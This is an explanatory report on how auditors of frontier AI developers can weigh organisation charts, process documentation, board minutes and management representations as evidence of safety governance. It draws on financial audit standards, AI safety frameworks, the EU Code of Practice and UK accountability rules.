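# Governance and process records as evidence in audits of frontier AI developers

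## What is audit evidence, and which governance records count as it?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. An audit of such a company is an independent, evidence-based examination of its claims or practices against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion that outsiders can use. Most outside assessments of AI developers so far have tested the models themselves, for instance for the ability to help with a cyberattack. An auditor may also want to know who in the company is responsible for safety, what those people have to do before a model is released, and whether they did it. Testing a model does not answer these questions, so the auditor needs governance records.

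Four kinds of governance record recur in proposals for AI audits. An organisation chart shows posts, who holds them and who reports to whom. Process documentation sets out the steps of a procedure and who performs them. Board minutes record what a board or one of its committees discussed and decided. A management representation is a signed statement in which management confirms facts or responsibilities to the auditor.

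### Audits and safety frameworks

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) describes an audit as an evaluation of whether something complies with criteria fixed in advance. For example, an accounting firm checks a company's financial statement against an accounting standard. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, checks a model against a list of tasks that the model must carry out on its own. METR does not call itself an auditor, but Schuett counts it as one for the sake of the argument. An audit is internal if the auditor belongs to the organisation being audited, and external otherwise.

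*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that external auditors verify an AI developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verifying, as the paper uses the term, means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in a training run. Both tasks require deep access to non-public information, which includes most governance records.

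Financial auditors can take their criteria from accounting standards. Because standards for AI safety are young, much of the discussion has settled on auditing a developer against its own safety framework, a written policy on which risks it tests for, which safeguards it applies and who decides. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted 12 companies that had published one by May 2025. The frameworks mostly concern catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. A typical commitment is that if tests show a model has reached a certain threshold of dangerous ability, the developer will apply certain protections before going further.

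Some commitments are too vague for any record to show whether a developer kept them. Anthropic's 2025 framework said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions, so it could hardly breach that clause by not seeking input. Homewood and colleagues want developers to replace such clauses with conditions that trigger a definite response. They warn that a review can otherwise become a box-ticking exercise, because almost any conduct satisfies commitments this vague.

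The same paper separates compliance reviews, which check whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. If a framework requires a new round of biological-weapons tests every 12 months, a compliance reviewer would ask for the dated test reports, while an adequacy reviewer would ask whether 12 months is too long a gap for a company that releases a stronger model every few months. A developer could pass either review and fail the other. Governance records are mainly evidence of compliance, and a clean compliance result is worth little if the framework's requirements are weak.

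(Homewood and colleagues write "review" rather than "audit" on purpose. A compliance review typically concerns a standard that an organisation has imposed on itself, and an audit typically involves a more formal process and gives more assurance.)

To check compliance, a reviewer can break a commitment down into controls, which are policies, procedures or technical measures meant to reduce a risk. Homewood and colleagues use the mock objective that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, should stay accurate after the model's release. They list five controls for this objective, including two named staff members who monitor the safety case, a quarterly threat-model review and a check-in meeting after each release. The reviewer marks each control as implemented or not. Checking these controls requires more than one kind of record. An organisation chart might name the two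 monitors, but only some kind of dated record could show that the quarterly reviews took place.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

The vocabulary for weighing such records comes from financial auditing. *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2022), from Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, defines audit evidence as the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the audit opinion. Under this broad definition, any of the four governance records can count as audit evidence once an auditor draws a conclusion from it, though how much weight it deserves is a separate question.

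Audit evidence includes information that contradicts management's assertions as well as information that supports them, according to *AS 1105*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under the Australian AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 500 Audit Evidence* (2015), which follows the international standard, missing information can also be evidence, such as when management refuses to provide a representation that the auditor has requested. By the same reasoning, if an AI developer cannot produce the minutes of the meeting at which its board supposedly approved a release, their absence can be evidence.

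Auditors need evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, which means it must be relevant to the claim and reliable. Suppose a developer claims that its head of safety approved all 20 of its model releases last year. Approval forms for three of those releases are relevant and perhaps reliable, but they cover only a small share of the releases. Because there are so few releases and each is important, the auditor would probably want to see the forms for all 20. The PCAOB gives a small population of large items as a case where examining everything may be the right choice. A letter from the chief executive vouching for all 20 releases covers the whole year, but it is weak in quality. Letters from nine more executives would not solve this, since the PCAOB says that more of the same type of evidence "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence". An organisation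 chart that names the head of safety may be accurate, but it has almost no relevance to whether she approved any release.

The PCAOB expects auditors to obtain more evidence as the risk rises, and less corroboration as the quality of the evidence improves. Relevance also depends on the direction of the test. An auditor who starts from the approval forms and looks for the matching releases learns whether the forms belong to real releases. To catch a release that nobody approved, the auditor has to start from a full list of releases and look for the forms.

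### Assurance, and the gap between design and operation

The amount of evidence auditors need depends on how confident their conclusion has to be. Reasonable assurance is the higher of the two usual levels. According to the AUASB, auditors reach it when, in their professional judgement, their evidence has reduced the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance, the lower level, rests on less work or less access.

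In the 20-release example, an auditor who read the release procedure and interviewed two managers might report, with limited assurance, that they had found no sign of an unapproved release. To conclude with reasonable assurance that the head of safety approved all 20, the auditor would need at least a release list tested for completeness and trustworthy evidence of approval for each one. Brundage and colleagues place limited assurance at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, where the auditor still relies heavily on what company staff say.

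Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that auditors need a minimum level of access to information to provide reasonable assurance. With less, they write, an auditor can offer only limited assurance and should explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion. A developer that withholds records therefore limits how much confidence anyone can take from the audit, however willing and able the auditor is.

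Gomez and colleagues also distinguish design effectiveness from operating effectiveness, which matters for every governance record. Design effectiveness is whether a control would achieve its aim if people carried it out as written. Operating effectiveness is whether they carried it out every time during the period under examination. A pre-release sign-off has a design fault if the head of safety receives the test results only after the release, or if her bonus depends on shipping on time. If the design is sound but she signed off only 17 of the 20 releases, the fault is in the operation.

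What staff do can differ from a company's documented procedures. Gomez and colleagues cite the audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, in which auditors who looked at the work itself found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. An auditor could not have found this by reading the procedures alone.

### Which evidence counts for more

Auditors roughly rank evidence by reliability. Under the PCAOB's standard, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company rather than from inside it, when the auditor obtains it directly rather than indirectly, and when it is an original document rather than a copy. ICPAK's *Audit Evidence*, guidance on the website of the Kenyan accountants' institute, adds that documentary evidence is more reliable than oral evidence.

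The four governance records are not especially strong evidence by these criteria. They are all written, which counts in their favour, but they all originate inside the company and reach the auditor through it. The AUASB names minutes of meetings and management representations as examples of internal evidence that is more reliable when an independent source corroborates it, and auditors do not base a conclusion on a signed representation alone.

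The order holds only "in general", though, and its exceptions matter as much for AI developers as the ranking itself.

An outside source has to know about the
 matter on which it gives evidence. A firm that spent two weeks testing a model through its public interface is independent of the developer, but it probably doesn't know who approved the model's release. If a third party attaches restrictions or disclaimers to its evidence, the PCAOB requires the auditor to consider how they affect the evidence's reliability. An evaluation report that the developer had the right to edit before publication would deserve the same caution.

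Outside evidence can also become less reliable if it reaches the auditor through the company. Under an amendment described in PCAOB (2025), an auditor who receives external information in electronic form from the company must understand where it came from and how the company received and kept it. The auditor must also test either whether the company has changed it or whether the company's controls over it work. The rule applies to audits of fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. By analogy, if a developer forwards an outside laboratory's safety report as a file, the auditor does better to get a copy directly from the laboratory.

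Internal evidence can be more reliable than its rank suggests when the company has effective controls over how staff produce and store it. For example, an approval that a ticketing system stamps with a time and user name, and that nobody can edit afterwards, is stronger evidence than an approval in a spreadsheet that the whole team can edit.

Direct observation is also limited, because it covers only the moment of observation and people may behave differently when watched. An auditor who sits in on one release meeting may not learn how such meetings usually go.

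The preference for written over oral evidence needs the most care when applied to governance records. A written procedure is reliable evidence that the procedure exists, but a frank engineer may be a better source on whether anyone follows it. The PCAOB does not accept inquiry of company staff alone as enough to support a conclusion that a control is effective. But the AUASB notes that inquiry may well produce evidence that something is wrong, so an interview can undermine a claim it could not establish alone. Auditors also have to weigh reliability together with relevance. Jim Hamilton's blog (2021) reports from PCAOB guidance that the two are interrelated, and that an auditor may face highly relevant information from a less reliable source, or less relevant information from a highly reliable one.

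### Four tiers of information

Homewood and colleagues sort the information a reviewer might ask for into four tiers and rate the confidentiality of each source. Gomez and colleagues adopt the same tiers and add what each tier is essential for. They distinguish three levels of audit. A model-level audit examines how the model behaves. A system-level audit examines what surrounds the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit examines who has the right to make decisions, who oversees them, and how concerns are escalated.

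| Tier | What it covers | Sources, with confidentiality rating (Homewood and colleagues) | Essential for (Gomez and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the company intends to govern safety | Organisation charts (low), management representations (low), board minutes (medium) | Planning an audit around the main risks; governance-level audits |
| Procedural | How the company turns policies into procedures | Process documentation (low), approval emails and request tickets (medium) | Planning; system-level audits; also supports model-level and governance-level audits |
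| Operational | How staff carry out the procedures day to day | Staff interviews (medium), walkthroughs of a workflow (high) | Governance-level and system-level audits of operating effectiveness |
| Technical | The models and their infrastructure | Evaluation results (high), system logs (high) | System-level and model-level audits |

Three of the four governance records are in the structural tier, and the fourth, process documentation, is in the procedural tier. None is in the operational or technical tiers.

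The ratings measure how sensitive a source is, not how much it proves, though more sensitive sources tend to prove more. Walkthroughs, operational messages and system logs bear closely on what people and machines did, and all three are rated high. External inquiry, in which the reviewer asks an outside party whether and to what extent the developer engaged that party, is a useful exception. Homewood and colleagues rate it low in confidentiality, and it provides evidence from outside the company.

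The low rating for process documentation seems to understate the security risk slightly. Gomez and colleagues see moderate security risk in the procedural tier as a whole, because a description of how a safeguard works may help someone get around it. A release checklist is probably harmless, but a document listing which patterns of use trigger a human check is riskier.

A review that used only structural sources would be quick and inexpensive, since senior staff could answer a short list of requests with documents they already had. Homewood and colleagues call this the "minimalist" option and acknowledge that the reviewer may miss gaps in compliance, has little to check the documents against, and can give only limited assurance that the company does what it promised. Their more ambitious option adds procedural sources and staff interviews, and their comprehensive option draws on all four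 tiers.

According to Gomez and colleagues, the structural tier provides evidence of a developer's stated intent rather than its real behaviour. They still call it the clearest case for unrestricted access, because an auditor without it cannot plan the work properly or examine governance more than superficially, while disclosure does the developer little harm beyond some embarrassment. Procedural records show the auditor how a control is designed, but in their view the auditor needs operational information to see how it operates.

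This is right about organisation charts but too strong about board minutes. A chart describes an arrangement that the company says it has. When minutes record a decision, they are also evidence of what the board did, on what date and with whom present. Gomez and colleagues partly concede this in an appendix, where they list unredacted board and risk committee minutes as evidence and suggest testing whether any deployment went ahead despite safety concerns that the minutes record as unresolved. That test treats the minutes as a record of conduct, though the auditor also needs to know what the company deployed and when. The tiers are a good guide to what a document is and how freely a developer can share it, but what it proves depends on the claim being tested.

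### Why governance matters to an auditor

Most governance records provide little evidence about behaviour, but Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor still has to examine governance together with models, systems and computing hardware. Otherwise, the auditor can draw the wrong conclusion about the company from accurate findings about one part of it, which they call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor may correctly find that a developer's best-known product is well controlled, but miss a less guarded model with wider permissions that the company runs for its own staff. Knowing who is responsible for which systems is one way to discover the second model.

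They also point out that governance information indicates how far to trust the other information, which is probably the more important point for governance records. Almost everything an auditor reads about a developer was written by someone at the developer. To judge it, the auditor needs to know how the company produces such documents, who is responsible for them and what incentives the writers face. The PCAOB's rule that company information is more reliable when the controls over it are effective follows the same logic.

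Two developers could write identical internal reports concluding that a new model has not reached the developer's threshold for dangerous cyber ability. At the first company, the testers report to the executive whose launch date depends on the result, and nobody else reads the draft. At the second, they report to someone with no stake in the launch, and another team repeats some of the tests before the report goes to the board. An auditor would have good reason to rerun more of the tests at the first company.

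One objection is that the auditor learns about reporting lines and review steps from charts and procedures that also come from the company, and so ends up using one set of internal documents to support another. Gomez and colleagues give an example in which relying on internal documents would have misled an auditor. Before the 2017 breach at Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, it had documented risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it had also left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

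The argument still holds despite the objection, but it supports doubt more strongly than trust. If a developer cannot say who approves a release, or if its chart and its written procedure name different people, the auditor has solid grounds to doubt the other documents and to test more of them directly. Charts and procedures that agree give much weaker grounds for trust, since a company can put its paperwork in order without changing how anyone works.

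## What does an organisation chart show about responsibility for safety?

An auditor who reads an organisation chart from top to bottom can confirm that a developer has a head of safety, but not that someone is responsible for each commitment the developer has made. The auditor will learn more by listing the commitments in the safety framework and then looking on the chart for the person responsible for each one.

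### Reading a chart against commitments

A framework might commit a developer to test every new model for dangerous cyber abilities, and to hold back any model that crosses a threshold until certain protections are in place. An auditor would first look for a named person who is responsible for this commitment. Naming only a department is not enough, because if staff skip a test, everyone in the department can say it was somebody else's job.

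The auditor then needs to know whether the owner can stop a release. Charts are poor evidence of this because they usually show who manages whom, and someone can manage many people without any say over a launch. The framework, a job description or a written delegation of authority is more likely to show whether the owner has this power. The auditor should also ask who can overrule the owner. Gomez and colleagues include override controls in the scope of a governance-level audit. If the chief executive can release a model despite the head of safety's objection, the head of safety has only an advisory role, even if the framework calls it approval.

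The owner's reporting line, resources and other duties also matter. A head of safety who reports to the head of product depends for her pay and promotion on someone whose launches she may have to delay. If she has a staff of two and no budget for outside testers, she can't check much, whatever her title. If she also runs a product, a safety test may make her miss her own deadline.

The most obvious defect is a commitment that no one is responsible for. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework stated that the company expected its concrete measures for each level of security to evolve substantially, but that statement doesn't tell an auditor whom to look for on the chart. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company should instead specify how it will choose new measures and who is responsible for implementing them.

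A commitment can also have too many owners. The mock controls of Homewood and colleagues include two monitors for a safety case, which is sensible if one covers for the other. But if nobody has decided who acts when the safety case goes out of date, each monitor may assume the other has dealt with it.

A vacant post is easy to spot on the chart if its box is empty, but harder if the company has named an acting holder, who may lack the permanent holder's authority. The auditor should find out who could have stopped a release during the vacancy, and whether that person knew they had that power.

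### The three lines model

An auditor can use the three lines model, a common way of dividing up risk management work, to judge whether a reporting line is a problem. Schuett explains that companies increasingly spread this work across teams such as legal, compliance and cybersecurity. Without coordination, the teams can duplicate work and leave some risks uncovered.

The first line consists of the people who provide the company's products and services. They take the risks and remain ultimately responsible for managing them. The second line supports them with expertise, but also monitors and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in core operations and gives the board independent assurance.

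Most listed companies have adopted the model, according to Schuett, although it has critics. It is especially popular in finance. US bank rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) set out separate roles for front line units, independent risk management and internal audit. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) similarly counts risk management, compliance and internal audit as control functions, with responsibilities independent from management.

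An auditor can trace the reporting line upwards from each team on the chart and see where the lines meet. The lines from research and risk management will normally meet at the chief executive, which is hard to avoid. If they meet lower down, at a head of research who manages both teams, the risk team is checking its own boss's work. Internal audit should report to the board, typically through its audit committee, without going through senior management.

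A team's name is a poor guide to which line it belongs to. A "safety team" at an AI developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which is first-line work, and then judge whether the refusals are good enough for release, which is second-line work. The chart would show one box, and the auditor would have to ask what the people in it do. Gomez and colleagues want internal auditors to be separate from safety teams as well as product teams, partly because auditors recruited from a safety team might audit controls they recently helped design. They suggest a cooling-off period, which an auditor could check for by comparing the current chart with last year's.

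A company may also outsource internal audit and keep only a liaison officer. The chart alone will then not show whether the provider reports to the board or to the managers it audits, but the contract should. Schuett warns that senior management can capture an internal audit function, so even a correct reporting line does not guarantee independence. The chart is better evidence that formal independence is missing than that independence exists in practice.

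### Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives auditors more definite criteria. Developers can follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act, but it is voluntary and they may show compliance by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains this and gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models with systemic risk, which the chairs who led its drafting understood as risk specific to the most advanced models. They assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have duties for such models, and named models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples.

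Under Commitment 8, signatories define responsibilities for systemic risk across all levels of the organisation, give the people responsible appropriate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. Measure 8.1 sets out four responsibilities and describes an arrangement for each. A company that adopts all four arrangements, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure.

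| Responsibility | Arrangement described in Measure 8.1 | What an auditor can look for on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of risk assessment and mitigation | A specific committee of the board in its supervisory role, or one or more suitable independent bodies | The committee or body, and who sits on it |
| Ownership: managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as a Head of Research, with lower-level duties assigned to operational managers | A chain from the executive to the manager of each research area or product |
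| Support and monitoring, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a Chief Risk Officer, who is not also responsible for core business such as research or product development | Whether the same name appears in a research or product post |
| Assurance to the board or another independent body that the measures are adequate | A party such as a Chief Audit Executive, supported by internal audit or an equivalent, and by external assurance as appropriate | A line to the board that does not run through the executives under review |

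The last three rows correspond closely to the three lines model. The Code's drafters wanted the people who create a risk to own it, so an auditor should not object merely because the Head of Product is responsible for the risks of her products. There would be a conflict if she were also the executive who monitors those risks.

The text leaves some room for weak arrangements. Companies can allocate the responsibilities to suit their governance structure, and the general list of levels includes internal and external assurance providers only "if available". Smaller companies can give oversight to a single board member. Measure 8.1 bars the monitoring executive from also being responsible for core business, but it does not specify whom that executive reports to. A Chief Risk Officer who reports to the Head of Product could satisfy the wording without being independent in practice. An auditor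 might still object under Measure 8.3, which gives sufficient independence for staff who assess risk as an example of a healthy risk culture.

Homewood and colleagues mention Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council as bodies that could receive a compliance review and consider it when making decisions. An organisation chart might show either body above or beside the executives, but an auditor would also need to know its members and powers to decide whether it provides independent oversight. A council made up of the executives whose models it reviews would not be independent, and one that can only recommend a delay could not prevent a launch. Google DeepMind is also part of a larger group, so a chart of the laboratory alone might omit people elsewhere in Google who decide on a launch.

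Measure 8.2 covers staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing resources. Most organisation charts show only staff, and only roughly. Computing resources may matter just as much for an AI developer, because a testing team that has to wait for computing time may get its results after the launch decision. The auditor would also need budgets and allocation records.

Measure 1.1 requires the framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk, so the auditor can compare the framework with the chart. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the Code, has a section on defining responsibilities and allocating resources. If a framework assigns monitoring to a Chief Risk Officer and the chart has no such post, either the post is vacant or one of the documents is out of date.

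### The UK's responsibilities maps

British financial regulation ties duties more tightly to individuals. The UK introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, in response to the financial crisis, so that a firm's senior decision-makers would be identifiable and know what they were accountable for, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026). The Authority supervises banks and insurers. The regime doesn't cover AI developers as such, but it shows what a more demanding organisation chart could look like.

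A financial firm that applies for approval of a senior manager submits a statement of responsibilities for that person and, where relevant, a management responsibilities map. These records are more useful than a chart alone because an auditor can compare each person's statement with the map to find duties that are missing from one or assigned differently in the other. Regulators also prescribe certain responsibilities that firms must allocate to senior managers. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), the main consideration is whether the person is the most senior employee or officer responsible for managing that area. By the same test, an AI developer that named a junior policy manager as the owner of its release threshold, while a vice-president ran the release process, would have named the wrong person.

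The FCA's rules also deal with some of the defects described above. The FCA allows shared ownership in some cases and has issued guidance on when a firm may split a prescribed responsibility. When someone covers a senior post temporarily, the firm now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a permanent or interim holder, and the stand-in may continue until the regulator decides. The conduct rules for senior managers also apply to the stand-in. An AI developer could similarly name a deputy for each safety post in advance and state whether the deputy can stop a release.

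The regime is becoming less demanding. Since 24 April 2026, firms have had up to six months to notify regulators of changes to their statements and maps, and they need to submit only the latest version if they make several changes in that time. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) states that the government also intends to repeal the detailed statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities and leave the matter to the regulators' rules. This requires primary legislation, and Forvis Mazars' *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* links the aim of reducing paperwork to a financial services bill in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026.

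Most respondents to the Treasury's consultation supported the change, complaining that they had to update statements for minor matters such as temporary delegations, new reporting lines and interim cover. Others said that statutory requirements help stop inconsistent internal governance from diluting responsibilities. The complaint is reasonable for filings with a regulator, but an auditor would need to see a temporary delegation if a developer released a model while its head of safety was on leave. An AI developer that copied the UK system would do well to record every change internally, even if it reported them only twice a year.

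### Why the date on the chart matters

An organisation chart is evidence about the period when it was in force, which may not be the period under audit. Gomez and colleagues describe how Monzo, a British bank, moved from a fully outsourced internal audit function to a mixed arrangement and then to a largely in-house team between 2018 and 2024. Even if the 2024 chart were accurate, an auditor who used it to find out who had checked the bank's controls in 2018 would look among its employees, although an outside provider did that work.

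AI developers may reorganise between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues cite Anthropic, which doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, as an example of change that can alter a company's risks before the next audit, especially if it creates new teams and departments. They also put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. At that rate, a company makes about three major releases a year, and its head of safety may change between them.

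Their paper also rates governance-level findings as the slowest to go out of date, on the grounds that oversight structures and decision authorities rarely change. This is probably right about the existence of a board committee. It is less convincing about who holds the posts lower down, and those are the people an auditor wants to match to particular decisions.

The auditor should therefore ask for the chart in force on the date of each release, and check the names against a source such as personnel records of start and leaving dates. A single chart produced for the audit is weaker evidence, since the company may have tidied it up. Signatories of the European Commission's Code must also keep their frameworks up to date and attach a changelog to each update, giving the version number, the date, and what changed and why. The framework describes how the company allocates responsibility, so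 older versions can help the auditor reconstruct who was meant to do what. They may not show a change of personnel, though, if the framework names posts and not people.

### What a chart leaves out

Even a complete and correctly dated chart shows only formal authority. A founder or chief scientist may have no formal role in releases but still decide every disputed one, because nobody wants to go ahead against their wishes. Conversely, a head of safety with a written veto may never use it if she expects the chief executive to replace her. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that well-designed oversight can fail under commercial pressure. An auditor is more likely to learn about these informal pressures by interviewing people who took part in a difficult decision than by studying reporting lines.

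Overruled objections don't appear on a chart either. It may show how an engineer could take a concern to the board, but not whether anyone tried, or what happened to them afterwards. Silence is not good evidence of agreement, since employees may, as Homewood and colleagues note, withhold concerns from a reviewer because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or stand to gain financially from a deployment. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture are more informative: anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use and the company acts on.

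Workload is the easiest of these gaps to overlook, because a chart with one clear owner for every commitment looks well organised. Some respondents to HM Treasury warned that having too few senior posts could put a disproportionate burden on the people who remain. The same could happen at an AI developer whose head of safety owned nine commitments, each requiring her to review something before each release. With three releases a year, she would have 27 reviews to do, and the chart would not show whether she spent a week or ten minutes on each.

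## Does process documentation show that a safety process was followed?

An auditor could learn more about those 27 reviews from process documentation than from a chart. The documentation might set out which test results the head of safety has to read before a release, how much time she gets and where she enters her decision. But it wouldn't show that she did any of this. For that, the auditor needs the records people leave when they carry out a procedure, and some reason to believe the records are genuine.

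### Policy, procedure and execution record

A policy states what a company requires. A procedure sets out the steps for meeting the requirement and who performs them. An execution record is a trace of someone performing those steps on a particular occasion.

Suppose a developer's policy is that the head of safety must approve every model before it goes to customers. Under the procedure, the release manager opens a ticket and attaches the test report for that version of the model. The head of safety has at least two working days to read the report, and then enters her decision and reasons on the ticket. Engineers may deploy the model only once the ticket shows her approval. The execution record is the ticket for one release, with the report attached and her approval entered at 14:10 on 3 March.

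The auditor can find faults in the design of the process by reading the policy and the procedure. For example, the release manager may be allowed to approve the ticket himself when the usual approver is away, or there may be no written rule for what happens if she refuses. But both documents would look the same if staff had ignored them all year, so only the tickets are evidence of whether staff followed the process.

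Even a ticket shows only that someone logged in as the head of safety approved a release at, say, 14:10. If the deployment log shows that customers were using the model by 13:50, the control failed on that occasion. If the release manager attached the report at 14:05, the head of safety had five minutes with it instead of two days, unless she had already seen it elsewhere. If the report covers an earlier version of the model, she approved a different version from the one the company released.

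A missing ticket is harder to interpret, since the approver may have given her approval over the phone. The auditor still can't count the release as approved without other evidence. If the procedure requires a ticket, staff departed from it whether or not she approved the release.

Homewood and colleagues place process documentation in the same procedural tier as approval emails and request tickets. This grouping makes sense for a discussion of confidentiality, but process documentation describes a procedure, while emails and tickets can show that someone followed it. If a developer promises an auditor "procedural information", the auditor should check that this includes completed records, such as a filled-in release checklist rather than a blank one.

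### Making a vague commitment testable

One of Homewood and colleagues' sample commitments is to "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report". A developer could arguably satisfy it by asking one friendly academic for comments the evening before launch.

To make the commitment testable, the developer has to decide who counts as external, how many people it will ask, how long they get, and what it will do with their objections. For example, it might commit to giving the full report to at least two reviewers with no financial tie to the company ten working days before the release decision, and to having the head of safety answer each objection in writing before she signs. An auditor could check each part against contracts, emails and dated replies.

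A procedure also needs to define ordinary words such as "release." If "release" means a public launch, the procedure will produce no record for a model that the company's engineers have been using for two months. Gomez and colleagues point out that current external assurance largely does not cover this kind of internal use before deployment, so whether anyone examines it at all could depend on the procedure's definition.

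Thresholds can be vague too. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, called its risk thresholds "speculative" and said they "will keep being refined". A reviewer checking whether OpenAI had acted when a model crossed a threshold would first have to find out what the threshold was on that date. Homewood and colleagues expect reviewers in this position either to spend significant time defining terms or to report that they cannot determine compliance. Reporting that compliance cannot be determined may annoy the developer, but it is better than giving a pass based on a guess.

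The developer should settle these definitions before the period under audit begins. If the auditor writes them afterwards, staff will be held to rules they had never seen. A developer that writes them afterwards can choose definitions that its records already meet.

A reviewer can also grade each commitment as written, without translating it first. Homewood and colleagues mention grading by pass or fail, by degree of compliance, or, less commonly, by degree of confidence that the company complied. This takes fewer resources, and outsiders can easily match the grades to the published framework. But two careful reviewers could grade the same conduct differently, and a developer that fails may not learn what to change.

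### Control frameworks

Control frameworks are the more common way to turn commitments into something an auditor can test. The developer, or a firm it hires, first lists objectives, which are the concrete outcomes needed to meet each commitment, then identifies the existing controls for each objective and designs any that are missing. Staff put the new controls into practice before the audit starts. The auditor then tests a random selection of controls for each objective and reports any deviations.

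The table lists Homewood and colleagues' five mock controls for keeping a safety case accurate after release, alongside records that an auditor could ask for. The paper does not specify these records.

| Control | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that staff carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Two team members are designated safety-case monitors | Their names and dates of appointment | Dated notes or corrections by the monitors |
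| Incident escalation protocol for the on-call engineer | The protocol | Tickets from incidents or drills, showing who called whom and when |
| User feedback triage system for product managers | A description of the system | User reports, with the date and outcome of each decision |
| Quarterly threat-model review | The schedule | Four dated reviews a year, with any changes that followed |
| Safety case check-in meeting after each release | The rule that requires it | Notes of a meeting for every release |

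On the paper's yes-or-no grading sheet, a hurried reviewer could mark the first three controls "yes" just because a document exists. The last two controls recur, so if the team held three of the four quarterly reviews, neither "yes" nor "no" is accurate. The reviewer would do better to write "three of four" and find out what happened in the missing quarter.

All five controls could also be in place while the safety case was out of date. None of them states who has to correct the safety case, or restrict the model, once a review finds a mistake. The two monitors may be meant to do it, but the control only requires their designation. This is a fault in the design, and an auditor who only ticked off controls would miss it. (The example is only an illustration, and a real framework would presumably contain more.)

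Homewood and colleagues favour some form of control framework in both their more ambitious and their comprehensive options. They expect staff to find controls easier to follow than vague commitments, and a reviewer can identify which control needs fixing. Auditors in finance and technology have used control frameworks for years, so there are standards to draw on. AI developers already use them for other purposes, such as Anthropic's certification under ISO 27001, an information security standard.

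The method can be expensive, particularly if the developer hires a professional services firm, and the developer may have to revise the framework before the next review. Controls can also be too rigid for new risks. If someone publishes a method for getting past a model's safeguards a week after the quarterly threat-model review, a team that follows the schedule literally won't consider it for almost three months. Also requiring a review after certain events would be safer, but the auditor would have more to check and would need a list of those events.

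### Maturity scales

A process maturity scale grades how well developed a process is. Homewood and colleagues adapt a generic five-level scale from the Institute of Internal Auditors and apply it to a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds.

| Level | The process in general | Forecasting of capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reactive | Informal and inconsistent | Little or no forecasting |
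| 2. Repeatable | More formal and documented; management understands it overall | A described process and a regular cycle, such as every quarter or after each release; some influence on management decisions |
| 3. Defined and managed | Fully defined and consistently executed, with adequate quality measures | Fully described and consistently executed; forecasts allow for emergent capabilities and feed fully into decisions on preparedness |
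| 4. Sustained | Management uses data and formal feedback to make decisions and improve the process | Regular outside feedback; measures of forecasters' accuracy; updates when new information arrives |
| 5. Optimized | Independently verified as best in class; staff regularly try new techniques | Accuracy consistently at the level of superforecasters, which a reviewer can reproduce; regular review of techniques |

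(Emergent capabilities are abilities that appear in a model without its developer having specifically trained for them. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records.)

The developer lists the processes its commitments require, describes what it expects of each, and sets a target level for each. The target is often level 3, since not every process has to be excellent. If the reviewer finds that a process has reached its target, the developer counts as compliant with the corresponding commitment.

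From level 2 upwards, the requirements cover both documents and conduct. For level 3, the reviewer has to see that staff made the forecasts consistently and that managers used them, so even a polished description of the forecasting process is not enough. Minutes of a planning meeting at which a forecast changed the date of a safety test would be good evidence that managers used the forecasts.

At level 5 the reviewer might recalculate the forecasters' Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. For a single yes-or-no forecast, the score is the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% chance that a model would cross a cyber threshold by June. If it did, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it didn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and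 the reviewer averages them over many forecasts. The result is useful only if the reviewer can be sure that staff made the forecasts before they knew the outcomes, because someone who could edit the spreadsheet in July could change the forecasts to match what happened.

A maturity scale suits processes that are complex or still undefined, and it lets a reviewer identify which part of a process needs work. But Homewood and colleagues expect the cost of creating and implementing one to be large, and the burden continues if compliance requires continual improvement. A scale may also draw attention to processes when the company needs a single fix, such as removing a former employee's access. Maturity scales are common in software development, but reviewers rarely use them to assess compliance.

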